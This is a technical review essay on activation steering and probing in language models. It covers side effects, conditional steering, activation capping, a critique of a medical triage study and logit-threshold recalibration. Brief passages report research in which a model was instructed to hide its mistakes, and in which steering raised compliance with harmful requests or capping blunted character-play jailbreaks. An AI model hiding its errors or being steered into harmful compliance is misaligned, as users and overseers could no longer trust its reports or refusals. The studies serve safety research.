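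No activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without also causing larger side effects. In the prompting baseline, a language model turned each concept into a short instruction, which went before the user's request. The table shows results for the 2-billion-parameter model on 50 of the concepts. A-PSR learns both a direction and how strongly to apply it to each token. The last method in the table adds the difference between two average hidden states, so it is the closest to CAA.

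| Method | Gain in concept (0–2 scale) | Loss of relevance (0–2 scale) | Loss of fluency (0–2 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

A-PSR is an option for someone who wants the strongest effect and can tolerate less relevant replies. The difference of averages did worse than prompting in every column. The overall ranking depends on weighting all eleven side effects equally. Yang and colleagues found that some steering methods beat prompting on particular measures, and that weak steering occasionally improved results on unrelated tasks.

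### Predicting what else will change

Benchmarks reveal only the side effects that someone thought to measure. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured many side effects at once, then tried to predict them without steering. They listed 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, conciseness and admitting uncertainty, and steered three open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters towards each behaviour for which steering worked reliably. Another model scored the replies on all 67 behaviours.

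Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, depending on the model. Many effects followed one pattern, in which replies became either longer and more helpful or shorter and plainer. The effect often depended on which behaviour in the pair was steered. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more, but steering it to admit uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this.

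This rules out the common shortcut of assuming that two steering directions have similar effects if their cosine similarity is high. Cosine similarity is the same whether A is compared with B or B with A, so it must give the same prediction for both. Even the best version of this shortcut explained at most 23% of the variation.

Ong and colleagues instead trained a linear map W on ordinary, unsteered text to predict how a change at the steered layer carries through to a later one. They also trained a linear probe r_j for each behaviour j at the later layer. The predicted effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is then

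(W v_i) · r_j

Among the 10% of effects it predicted would be largest, the method got the direction right 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was worse at predicting size. Knowing which behaviours tend to change under any steering was a better way to identify the largest effects. The method could help a developer decide what to test, but it can't replace testing. It also predicts ratings of behaviour rather than points lost on MMLU.

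Cosine similarity may still predict some safety effects. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) used CAA on six models and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. Steering Qwen 2.5 14B towards "self-awareness" raised compliance from 4% to 42%. In five of the six models, a steering direction's similarity to the model's refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how steering affected one simple jailbreak. Ong and colleagues found no such relationship between that similarity and refusal, but they rated refusal across six sets of prompts, most of them harmless, while Li and colleagues counted successful attacks. Li and colleagues also found that the same similarity to the refusal direction had a larger effect in larger Qwen models, so results from small models may understate the risk in large ones.

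### A small loss on most inputs

Whether a side effect matters depends on how often the model meets the inputs that steering helps. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 2% of inputs are logic problems. Steering raises accuracy on them by 30 points and lowers it by 1 point on everything else. The overall change is

0.02 × 30 − 0.98 × 1 = −0.38 points

Steering improves accuracy on logic problems by thirty times as much as it reduces accuracy on other inputs. The model still gets worse overall because logic problems make up less than 1 in 31 inputs (3.2%), the share needed to break even.

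With a detector that turned steering on for 95% of the logic problems and only 2% of the other inputs, the net change would be 0.02 × 0.95 × 30 − 0.98 × 0.02 × 1, a gain of 0.55 points. Conditional steering therefore looks far better than constant steering, if the detector rarely turns steering on for ordinary text.

### Steering only past a boundary

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, April 2026) examines a case where that condition fails. The researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to hide its own mistakes and then steered it back towards honesty. They trained a classifier to separate honest from dishonest hidden states, which gave them a direction v of length 1 and a boundary m. A token with hidden state h has the reading ρ = h · v, and readings below m count as dishonest.

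Of the three methods compared, the always-on method adds the same vector to every token. The other two change only tokens whose ρ is below the boundary m. The target method moves each of these tokens to a fixed point well inside the honest region. The mirror method adds 2α(m − ρ)v, so tokens just below the boundary barely move.

| Steering of Llama 3.3 70B | Honesty score (0–100) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
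| None | 24 | 82.2 |
| Always on | 75 | about 69 |
| Conditional, target | 77 | 65.8 |
| Conditional, mirror | 62 | 78.9 |

Steering towards honesty with the target method lowered the MMLU score by 16 points, more than steering all the time did. Herbster and colleagues explain that many tokens in neutral text, including MMLU questions, fell below the honesty boundary, so the method steered them even though nothing was wrong with the text. Steering towards compassion with the same method lowered the score by only 4 points.

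The mirror method used the same boundary but lost only about 3 points of accuracy, because it moves neutral tokens less when they are mistaken for dishonest ones. If the boundary is 0, the target is 10 and α is 4, a neutral token with a reading of −0.1 moves by 10.1 under the target method but only 0.8 under the mirror method. A dishonest token at −2 moves by 12 under the target method and 16 under the mirror method. However, the mirror method also restored less honesty than the other two.

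Activation capping is gentler still. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, introduced it in January 2026 to stop models from slipping out of their usual role as a helpful assistant. They subtracted a model's average hidden state while it played other characters from its average as the assistant. With v as the resulting direction and τ as the limit, the rule is

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

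Capping never pushes a hidden state past the limit τ. If v has length 1 and τ is 5, a state with a reading of 3 moves up to 5, and one with a reading of 7 stays as it is.

Capping activations in several neighbouring layers of Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Lu and colleagues measured no overall loss on four benchmarks covering instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. However, they used these same benchmarks to choose the layers and the limit, whereas Raj retested on fresh questions. Lu and colleagues also based their choice on the sum of the changes across the four benchmarks, so a gain on one could hide a loss on another.

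The limit was also close to the assistant's average reading. If its readings spread evenly around that average, capping acts on about half of its ordinary replies. It probably does little harm because it shifts the activations only slightly in most of them. This suggests that how much a conditional method lowers accuracy depends as much on how far it shifts the inputs it alters by mistake as on how many it alters.

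### What carries over to logic

Raj's procedure would work for logic steering with little change. A researcher could set a limit on accuracy loss, choose a steering strength that stays within it, and retest on new questions. The choice of which tasks the limit covers would matter a great deal. Gemma 2 9B lost 10 points on ProntoQA under Valentino and colleagues' steering, which would have exceeded even a 5-point limit that included that test.

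Raj's percentages for CAA don't apply to Maraia and colleagues' Abstractors. CAA adds one vector at one layer, while Abstractors change the hidden state far more and visibly reduce factual accuracy. Even when the loss of accuracy is tolerable, steering may not correct the answers, as a medical triage test shows.

Boundaries and caps are harder to apply to truth than to honesty, because they work only when one side is always better. More honesty is nearly always better than deception, but a model should represent true statements as true and false ones as false. Keeping every statement above some minimum on a truth direction would push the model to accept both a claim and its negation.

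A contradiction is a relation between two answers, so each hidden state can look normal on its own. If a model accepts both "Madrid is in Spain" and "Madrid is not in Spain", its hidden states show no sign of the contradiction while it processes the first sentence. A detector would have to run the model on both sentences and compare the results, which roughly doubles the computation.

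## Correcting activations in a medical triage test

A model can be inconsistent when two of its answers disagree, but also when its hidden states indicate one answer and it gives another. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing the hidden states can fix this mismatch. A probe on one model's hidden states separated dangerous medical cases from harmless ones almost perfectly, while the model seemed to miss more than half of the dangerous ones. The best intervention corrected a quarter of those misses.

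### The cases and the interventions

The test has 400 short cases. A physician wrote 200 of them, and 132 of those contain a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. The other 200 are real messages about patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, and only 12 of those contain a hazard. Each model had to say in its own words whether there was a hazard and what to do about it. A program then searched the reply for phrases such as "call 911" or "same day". If it found none, the reply counted as reporting no hazard.

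Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and wrongly flagged 40 of the 256 benign cases (16%). The other model, Steerling-8B, has a layer of 33,732 named concepts whose values people can read and change. It detected 51 hazards (35%) but wrongly flagged 78 benign cases (30%), so it was barely better than chance. Both models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Guide Labs' announcement, *Steerling-8B*, compares its model with LLaMA 2 7B.

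Basu and colleagues set the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard to fixed values between 0 and 1 in Steerling. For Qwen, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of many features, each meant to be active only occasionally. They found 3,695 features at layer 14 whose activity differed between hazardous and benign cases. They fixed the top 20 at their average level in cases where Qwen had detected the hazard, or at twice that level.

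The remaining two interventions on Qwen were ordinary steering with strength α, at neighbouring layers, along the direction

d = (average h for detected hazards − average h for missed hazards) / (length of that difference)

Basu and colleagues call this "activation patching" at layer 22 and "truthfulness separator vector steering" at layer 23, though neither is patching as Irpan and colleagues use the term.

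| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to high but normal values | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | −5 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Qwen: autoencoder features fixed | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: layer 22, α = 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
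| Qwen: layer 22, α = 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Qwen: layer 23, α = 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: layer 23, α = 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |
| Qwen: random direction, α = 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: random direction, α = 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |

The Steerling rows cover only the physician-written cases. The best intervention, at layer 23 with α = 10, raised the number of hazards Qwen detected from 65 (45%) to 80 (56%).

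### Real changes and noise

On Steerling, changing the hazard concepts did no better than changing random ones, and both did more harm than good. Oddly, switching the hazard concepts off was one of the better settings for hazard detection.

Random variation between runs could explain all of these results. Steerling's answers seem to have been sampled at temperature 1, so a second run could differ from the first without any intervention. Steerling detected 36% of the physician-written hazards, so if its answers in a second run were unrelated to those in the first, it would correct about 30 of the 85 misses and lose about 30 of the 47 detections. That is close to the 26 and 29 for random concepts. The values Basu and colleagues changed were also tiny before the intervention, averaging about 0.05. A second run without the intervention would have settled this, but they don't report one.

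A similar problem affects the weak pushes on Qwen. The baseline model sampled its answers at random, while the steered model always picked the most likely token. The researchers seem to have compared the two directly, since the same 65 detections and 79 misses appear throughout. Some answers would then have changed only because the tokens were picked differently. This may be why three different pushes of length 1, one of them random, each corrected exactly as many answers as it made wrong.

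The stronger pushes did have a real effect. If 23 answers change and each is equally likely to get better or worse, a split as uneven as 19 to 4 happens by chance about 0.3% of the time. At α = 5, the steering direction gained 10 cases at layer 23 while a random one lost 6. (The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at α = 10.)

But Basu and colleagues built the direction from the same 144 cases on which they tested it, and they report the best of five strengths. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used a more careful test on a question-answering benchmark, taking a direction for correctness from 200 questions and testing it on 617 others. It reports a specific effect of at least 4 percentage points in all six models. So steering towards correct answers can work on new questions, though this effect was also modest.

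The strength of a push of 10 is hard to judge because Basu and colleagues don't report the length of the hidden state. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) points out that a steering strength means little without that length. It gives a typical length of about 50 at layer 10 in models stored at the precision used here, which would make a push of 1 about 2% of the hidden state's length and a push of 10 about 20%. Basu and colleagues steered much later in the network, where hidden states are usually longer.

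Holding 20 features fixed, even at twice their usual level, changed none of Qwen's 144 verdicts, and holding random features fixed changed none either. The method also replaces the hidden state with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction of it, which should alter the text at least a little. The fact that nothing changed suggests that the edit may never have reached the rest of the computation, perhaps because of a programming error. That is a guess, but the result is weak evidence about autoencoders either way.

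Basu and colleagues probably also chose their features poorly. They selected features based on how each responded to the cases, but Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that few features both respond to the input and change the output. When they kept only features with a measurable effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that the features with the highest statistical scores are not the best for steering. Basu and colleagues' autoencoder was also not very sparse, with an average of 1,455 features active on each token.

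### The missing false alarms

Basu and colleagues report how many benign cases each model flagged before the interventions, but not after. They ran all 400 cases through the Steerling interventions, so they had the later counts for at least one model.

The omission matters because steering towards "hazard" could raise detection by making Qwen flag more cases overall, including benign ones. Before steering, Qwen correctly dismissed 216 benign cases. If steering turned 15 of these into false alarms, they would cancel out the accuracy gained from the 15 extra detections. If it flipped 24% of them, the same share as it flipped among the missed hazards, it would add 52 false alarms and lower specificity from 84% to 64%.

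A missed emergency is worse than a false alarm, so a hospital might accept more false alarms to catch more emergencies, but it would need to know how many more of each to expect. Only 6% of the real messages contained a hazard. In 1,000 such messages, a 10-point rise in detection would catch 6 more hazards, and each point of lost specificity would add about 9 false alarms.

The researchers also didn't run a general benchmark, so they could have missed the kind of loss that Raj measured. They tried a better prompt on Steerling, adding an instruction to watch for signs of urgency, but didn't try one on Qwen.

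### How large is the gap?

Basu and colleagues' main finding is a gap of 53 percentage points between what Qwen "knows" and what it does, which they calculated by subtracting Qwen's sensitivity (45.1%) from the probe's AUROC (98.2%). These are different quantities. Sensitivity is the share of hazards detected at one threshold, and a model can raise it to 100% by flagging everything. AUROC measures how well the probe ranks hazards above non-hazards across all thresholds, and guessing gives 50%.

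Their appendix allows a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96.25% of the cases correctly, and Qwen's replies were right on 281 of the 400, or 70.25%. The accuracy gap is therefore 26 points, about half the headline figure.

Much of that gap comes from the program that checked Qwen's replies. It looked for phrases such as "call your doctor", but the prompt described Qwen as helping a care coordinator, so Qwen often wrote phrases like "contact the patient's healthcare provider". The keyword list also omits "contact doctor", which the prompt gave as an example of a recommended action. A refined program raised Qwen's measured sensitivity from 45.1% to 72.9%, or 105 of the 144 hazards. So Qwen had probably reported about half of the 79 "missed" hazards in words the first program didn't recognize.

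This could bias the measured effects of steering, although Basu and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because the same program read the replies before and after. For example, if steering changed "contact the patient's provider" to "call your doctor", the program would count a corrected error even though the advice was the same. Basu and colleagues also built the steering direction from the difference between replies that contained the keywords and replies that didn't, so the direction may partly represent phrasing. Only a new count with the refined program could show how many of the 19 corrections were real.

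The probe has problems of its own. Of the 144 hazards, 132 are in the physician-written half, while 188 of the 256 benign cases are real messages. A rule that calls every physician-written case a hazard would be right on 80% of cases, which is better than Qwen, and would have an AUROC of

½ × (132/144 + 188/256) = 0.83

A probe could separate many hazards from benign cases by recognising a physician's writing style. Basu and colleagues don't give the probe's scores within each half of the data, but their overall figures limit how low those scores could be. There are 144 × 256 = 36,864 ways to pair a hazard with a benign case, and an AUROC of 0.982 means the probe ranked about 680 of them wrongly. The physician-written half contains 8,976 of these pairs, so even if all the mistakes were in that half, its AUROC would be about 0.92. The probe must therefore have picked up more than the source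 of the case.

The real messages contain only 2,256 of the pairs, so the probe's AUROC on them could be as low as 0.70. If its overall AUROC were 0.968, the lower end of the confidence interval, its AUROC on the real messages could be worse than chance. The probe made 15 mistakes overall, so it could have missed all 12 hazards in the real messages.

It is also doubtful that the probe measures medical knowledge. Its AUROC was already 0.964 at the first layer, where the model has done almost no processing, and never fell below 0.95 at later layers. The probe's input was an average over all the tokens of the case, which at the first layer is little more than a list of the words in it. The probe also learned from hundreds of labelled cases, whereas Qwen had no examples. A simple classifier based on word counts might have done nearly as well, but the researchers didn't try one.

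Stronger models showed a smaller gap on a different measure. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) compared models' written reasoning about cancer cases with their final decisions. In 3.1% to 9.1% of cases, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the decision didn't reflect it. Measuring this gap doesn't require a probe, because the reasoning and the decision are both in the model's reply.

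### Do later layers undo the change?

Even with a better measurement, most of the missed hazards would probably have gone undetected. Basu and colleagues suggest that fixing autoencoder features had no effect because later layers compensate for a change made at one layer, but they didn't test this explanation.

Compensation does occur in language models. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they disabled one attention layer, another made up for part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for single attention heads. A head's direct effect is what it adds to the logit of the correct next word without help from later components. They defined

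self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair appeared in several families of models, but it was partial and varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes the rest of the network overcorrected. Perhaps 30% of the effect came from the step that rescales the hidden state before the output. Removing a component often makes the hidden state shorter, so the rescaling enlarges what remains.

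Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing is actually being repaired. They had four models, including Qwen 2.5 7B, judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers weakened the signal in those neurons by degrees and measured how much each later component supported the correct verdict. Within the normal range of activity, its contribution E was close to a straight line:

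E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal, where 1 is normal, 0 is absent and −1 is reversed. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ that clearly differed from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The components with negative slopes counteract the signal. Many of them already oppose the verdict in the unmodified model, and they oppose it less as the signal weakens. The apparent repair is this reduction in opposition.

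If the same linear relationship holds when a signal is strengthened, the opposition to it would also grow, and steering would be less effective. This is an extrapolation, because Ahmad and colleagues only weakened and reversed signals. They also picked components whose weights favour or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so counterweights may be less common elsewhere.

Two studies of steering itself are more direct. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes replies in which steering led a model off topic before the model corrected itself partway through. These corrections reduced the effect of steering but didn't remove it. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that steering Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a close relative of the triage model, worked less well at layers 23 and 24 than at neighbouring layers. Adding the vector just after the rescaling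 step at the start of the next layer largely restored its effect, so that step was the cause. Basu and colleagues steered at about the same depth.

Compensation is a well-supported explanation for why steering would have a weaker effect than expected, but a poor explanation for why it would have none, because every study that measured compensation found it was only partial. Basu and colleagues propose overcoming it by steering several layers at once, as *CircuitSteer* (2026) does and as Maraia and colleagues did for syllogisms, but nobody has tried this on the triage cases.

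### Information that takes another route

Another possibility is that the intervention changes one copy of the information while the answer depends on another. Basu and colleagues suggest this for Steerling, whose named concepts may contribute little to its answers. They found that 99.92% of the concept values were below 0.01, and that the steered concepts averaged 0.053 in detected hazards and 0.051 in missed ones. The steered concepts therefore hardly distinguish the two groups, but these results don't show where the relevant information is stored.

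Ahmad and colleagues have better evidence of parallel routes, though it comes from true-or-false verdicts rather than triage. Qwen has two main neurons for the verdict, at layers 22 and 24. In models with two such neurons, changing both had a larger effect on later components than changing either alone. For small changes, the combined effect was larger than the sum of the two separate effects, because changing only one neuron left the other still carrying part of the signal.

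The information may also be at a different token from the one the pushes changed. The triage probe averaged activations over the whole case, while the pushes at layers 22 and 23 changed only the last token. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) examined both the case text and the answer token in two Gemma models and Qwen3-8B. A probe on the case text identified emergencies with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. At the token where the model picks a multiple-choice answer, the information was weaker, and the medical features the study had identified weren't active.

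That experiment had only 60 cases and used multiple-choice answers, whereas the models in the triage test wrote freely. It also measured only direct effects on the output. Still, its results make it plausible that a probe could read urgency from a patient's message while the token that starts the reply carries much less information about it. Basu and colleagues could check this by running their probe on the last token alone.

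They also point out that words such as "emergency" and "ambulance" ranked very low among Qwen's predictions at every layer, and conclude that the hazard information is spread through the hidden state. A simpler explanation for the low rankings is that they looked at predictions for the first word of the reply, and a free-form reply is unlikely to open with "ambulance" even when it goes on to recommend one.

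### Readable directions and effective ones

Even if nothing compensates and there is only one route, a direction that is easy to read may have little influence on the answer. A simplified model with two numbers in its hidden state shows why. Suppose the first number is 5 for every hazard and −5 for every benign case, so a probe that reads it is always right. The answer depends on a different direction *u*, of length 1, and the logit margin for "hazard" is

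m = u · h, with u = (0.05, 0.999)

A hazard with hidden state (5, −2) has a margin of 0.25 − 2.00 = −1.75, so the model misses it. A push of 10 along the readable direction *v* = (1, 0) changes the margin by

Δm = α(u · v) = 10 × 0.05 = 0.5

The hidden state is now (15, −2). The probe's reading has tripled, but the margin is −1.25 and the model still misses the hazard. Changing the answer would have taken a push of 35 along the readable direction, or 1.75 along *u*. Almost all of the longer push would be in directions that don't affect this answer but might affect others.

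The 0.05 is the cosine similarity between the two directions. It is small, but about three times the 0.017 or so that a random direction in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions would typically have with *u*. So a direction can be more relevant to the answer than a random one and still barely change the answer.

Real networks aren't linear, but for small pushes they behave approximately as if they were. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, used this approximation to study why some directions steer so weakly. They tested 50 concepts in four models, including Qwen 2.5 7B, and split the effect of a push into three factors:

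- how much the output responds to any movement in that direction
- how readily the concept's words can become more likely at that point in the text
- how well the resulting change in the output matches the concept

The effect fell by 84% when the first factor was low and by 95% when the second was low. When the match was poor, the push could make the concept less likely. In Qwen, the output was sensitive to the equivalent of only about 23 directions at a time, and the best direction for a given concept changed with the context. Using a single fixed push for every patient would therefore work in only some cases.

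Shafran and Geva then trained probes that could use only directions the output was sensitive to. Steering Qwen with these probes worked 57% better than with ordinary ones. Across the four models, the new probes detected the concept slightly less accurately, with a typical accuracy of 90.4% instead of 93.8%. This is good evidence that ordinary probes rely partly on information the model doesn't use, though the task was to make models mention a topic, not to correct their verdicts.

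Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. The range runs from the plain difference between the average hidden states of two groups of examples to a direction adjusted to avoid dimensions in which examples within a group vary a lot. The adjustment helps a probe separate the groups, but it doesn't help steer the model from one to the other. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference than the best direction for probing was in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. Steering along each direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, which made the comparison fair.

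The rule did not hold in *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which tried to control which of two conflicting instructions Llama 3.1 8B follows. The difference of averages separated the cases best but steered poorly, scoring 0.156, while an average of four trained probes scored 0.530. In both studies, the direction that best separated the cases was not the one that steered best.

This weakens the triage study's main conclusion. Basu and colleagues steered Qwen along the difference between detected and missed hazards, rather than the direction that separates hazards from benign cases with 98% AUROC. The direction they used separated detected from missed hazards with an AUROC of 0.81, and its cosine similarity with the difference between hazards and benign cases was only 0.50. Only the autoencoder features were chosen to tell hazards from benign cases, and that experiment may not have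 worked as intended. So the study leaves open whether the "knowledge" it found could be used to correct the model's answers.

### Two direct tests

Two other studies did steer models along the same direction they used to read the hidden state. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested six sizes of the open Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, using published copies of each from eight stages of training. On simple tasks with a designated correct answer, a probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every size from the earliest stage tested. Xun then pushed the hidden state along the probe's direction and compared the resulting change in the answer's logit margin with the change from random pushes of the same length.

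In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training stage, the push had no more effect than a random one. In four others, all early in training, it moved the margin the wrong way. It helped in one, but that effect was gone by the next stage. Stronger pushes made no difference in the combinations where the first push had failed.

This is strong evidence that a readable direction can be useless for steering, but not that the models had relevant knowledge and failed to use it. At the earliest stage, the larger models' answers were close to guesswork, while the probe was already almost perfect. As with the first layer of Qwen, the probe may have picked up on something obvious in the wording of the prompt. The measurements were also less precise for larger models, so even the largest effect in the experiment would have been hard to distinguish from noise in those models. Xun steered with probe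 directions, and a simple difference between average activations might have worked better.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied an effect from behavioural economics, in which people take different risks after a loss depending on whether it has been settled or exists only on paper. They used a difference of averages over 756 pairs of prompts to compute a direction in Gemma 3 4B that separates paper outcomes from settled ones. The direction also separated new prompts. They then steered the model along this direction while it chose how much to bet, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, and how much risk to take, from 1 to 5.

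The median change in both choices was zero at every strength. The average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs whether the steering was towards "settled" or "paper", so the direction wasn't controlling the choice. About a quarter of the replies were unusable, often because steering disrupted their format.

However, steering may have had little to control. When the researchers asked Gemma directly whether an outcome was settled or on paper, it was right only 52% of the time, and steering changed its answers only slightly. Some of these prompts accidentally contained the instructions twice. If a model can't report a distinction, it isn't surprising that the distinction doesn't affect its bets. In the triage test, by contrast, Qwen reported most of the hazards once the researchers counted its replies correctly.

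This explanation for the missed hazards has the most support from experiments on other tasks, but nobody has tested it on the triage cases. Testing it would require computing which direction changes Qwen's answer on each case and comparing that with the direction the probe reads. Some of the misses may have a simpler cause, such as a poorly set answer threshold.

Basu and colleagues also suggest leaving Qwen unchanged and using the probe as a separate alarm that sends doubtful cases to a person. An alarm only has to read the hidden state, so it doesn't matter whether changing that state would influence Qwen's answer. The alarm would still have to work on real messages, and 12 hazards are too few to show that it does.

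## When the model computes the right verdict and still answers wrongly

Some of the missed hazards in the triage test may have come from a poorly set answer threshold. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) demonstrate this problem in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They asked Qwen3 0.6B, a very small open model, 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the conclusions did, but the model answered YES every time. Yet a linear probe on its hidden states ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96, and the model's logit margin did so with 0.89. So most of the information reached the logits, and the model lost it when the threshold turned them into an answer.

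### Conclusions with one thing changed

The premises come from a collection made for *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025). It applies 30 logical structures, each a proof of 8 to 16 steps, to 20 subjects, giving 600 sets of premises. Villuri and colleagues paired every set once with its true conclusion and once with a foil, a false conclusion that differs from the true one in one respect. In 527 foils, the change reverses a negation. The others replace one thing with another or swap two parts of the sentence. For example, if the premises imply that an application builds and a module has passed its tests, the foil might say that the module builds and the application has passed. The model also answered YES to 503 foils that a program produced from fixed rules.

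The researchers trained the probe on 29 structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for all 30, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising structures. Its AUROC was at most 0.60 in the first few layers and reached about 0.95 by layer 16, whereas the triage probe was already almost perfect at the first layer. The gradual rise suggests that the probe detects something Qwen computes about the conclusion, not just particular words.

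The verdict the model computes probably depends partly on how plausible the conclusion sounds. When the researchers removed the premises from the prompt, a probe still reached an AUROC of 0.82 overall and 0.93 on negations. The premises mattered most for foils that keep the same words but swap their roles, where AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.59 without them. Because most of the foils reverse a negation, conclusions that sound wrong on their own account for much of the headline AUROC of 0.96. A model that relies on this signal could still reject valid arguments with implausible conclusions, as models do with syllogisms.

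### All the margins on one side

Suppose two valid conclusions have logit margins of 5.2 and 4.9, and two invalid ones have margins of 4.4 and 4.1. Both valid conclusions rank above both invalid ones, but all four margins are positive, so the model answers YES to everything and gets half the questions right. With a threshold of 4.65 instead of zero, it would get all four right.

Qwen's margins followed this pattern, though less neatly. All 1,200 were positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

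Villuri and colleagues then varied the wording, the answer words and the order of the options for five models from three families. Across 90 combinations, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93), and it was no better than guessing once the margin was more than about two standard deviations away. Some such relation is unavoidable, because the ranking and the threshold together determine the answers. The more informative finding is that the ranking changed much less than accuracy across prompts.

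Hasan and colleagues saw the same lean towards YES in Qwen3 0.6B on inferences involving words such as "probably" and "might". On questions without negation, the model accepted 99.7% of valid inferences but rejected only 3.0% of invalid ones. Stronger models lean less, and not all towards YES. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 99.4% of the valid inferences and rejected 64.8% of the invalid ones, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted 67.1% and rejected 88.7%. These percentages can't show whether the errors come from the threshold or the ranking, because telling the two apart requires the margins.

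### Moving the threshold

To repair the answers, Villuri and colleagues fitted a single number τ on 29 structures and used it on the remaining one. The model answered YES only if

z_YES − z_NO > τ

For Qwen3 0.6B, τ was about 2.93, which amounts to requiring a 95% probability of YES when only YES and NO are possible. The table shows the results for three sizes of Qwen3.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
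| Free replies, accuracy (%) | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
| Forced choice of YES or NO (%) | 50.0 | 92.3 | 94.3 |
| Forced choice with fitted threshold (%) | 81.0 | 92.7 | 94.2 |
| Logit margin, AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe, AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The smallest model's accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and required no labelled answers, only the knowledge that half of the conclusions were valid. Burns and colleagues made a similar adjustment to models' answers before comparing them with contrast-consistent search. A median threshold makes half of the answers NO, so the remaining 228 errors split evenly between valid and invalid conclusions. Because the model had been accepting every conclusion, the new threshold corrected 486 answers and made 114 correct ones wrong.

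The 8B model's threshold was already in the right place, though Villuri and colleagues also credit the correction with raising the model's accuracy from 85% to 94%. The model wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 free replies, and these counted as wrong. Forcing it to choose between the two words gave 94.3% without a fitted threshold.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect on the smallest model as fitting a threshold. Its accuracy rose to 81.4%, and its average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01. The AUROC of the margin barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples mainly re-centred the margins, though they also reordered some questions, as the rank correlation of 0.79 between the margins before and after shows. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) found something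 similar when GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, rated how well exam questions separate good students from weak ones. Worked examples helped it use the right scale for its ratings but didn't help it rank questions of the same difficulty.

Letting Qwen3 0.6B reason for up to 2,048 tokens gave 90.2% accuracy, better than either repair. The probe's accuracy was about the same, at 89.8%, but reasoning requires no access to logits or hidden states.

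### Three failures with different remedies

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons a model's answers might be no better than guesses. Comparing the probe with the logit margin shows which applies.

| Failure | Probe | Logit margin | Moving the threshold | Changing hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted threshold | Ranks well | Ranks well | Works | Unnecessary |
| Misaligned readout | Ranks well | Near chance | Fails | Could work |
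| No verdict computed | Near chance | Near chance | Fails | Fails |

In a misaligned readout, the hidden state contains the verdict, but along a direction that the final step doesn't use. The readable but ineffective direction in the simplified triage model is an example. Qwen3 0.6B's problem was mostly a shifted threshold, with some misalignment. Fitting the threshold recovered 31 of the roughly 40 points between the model's accuracy and the probe's.

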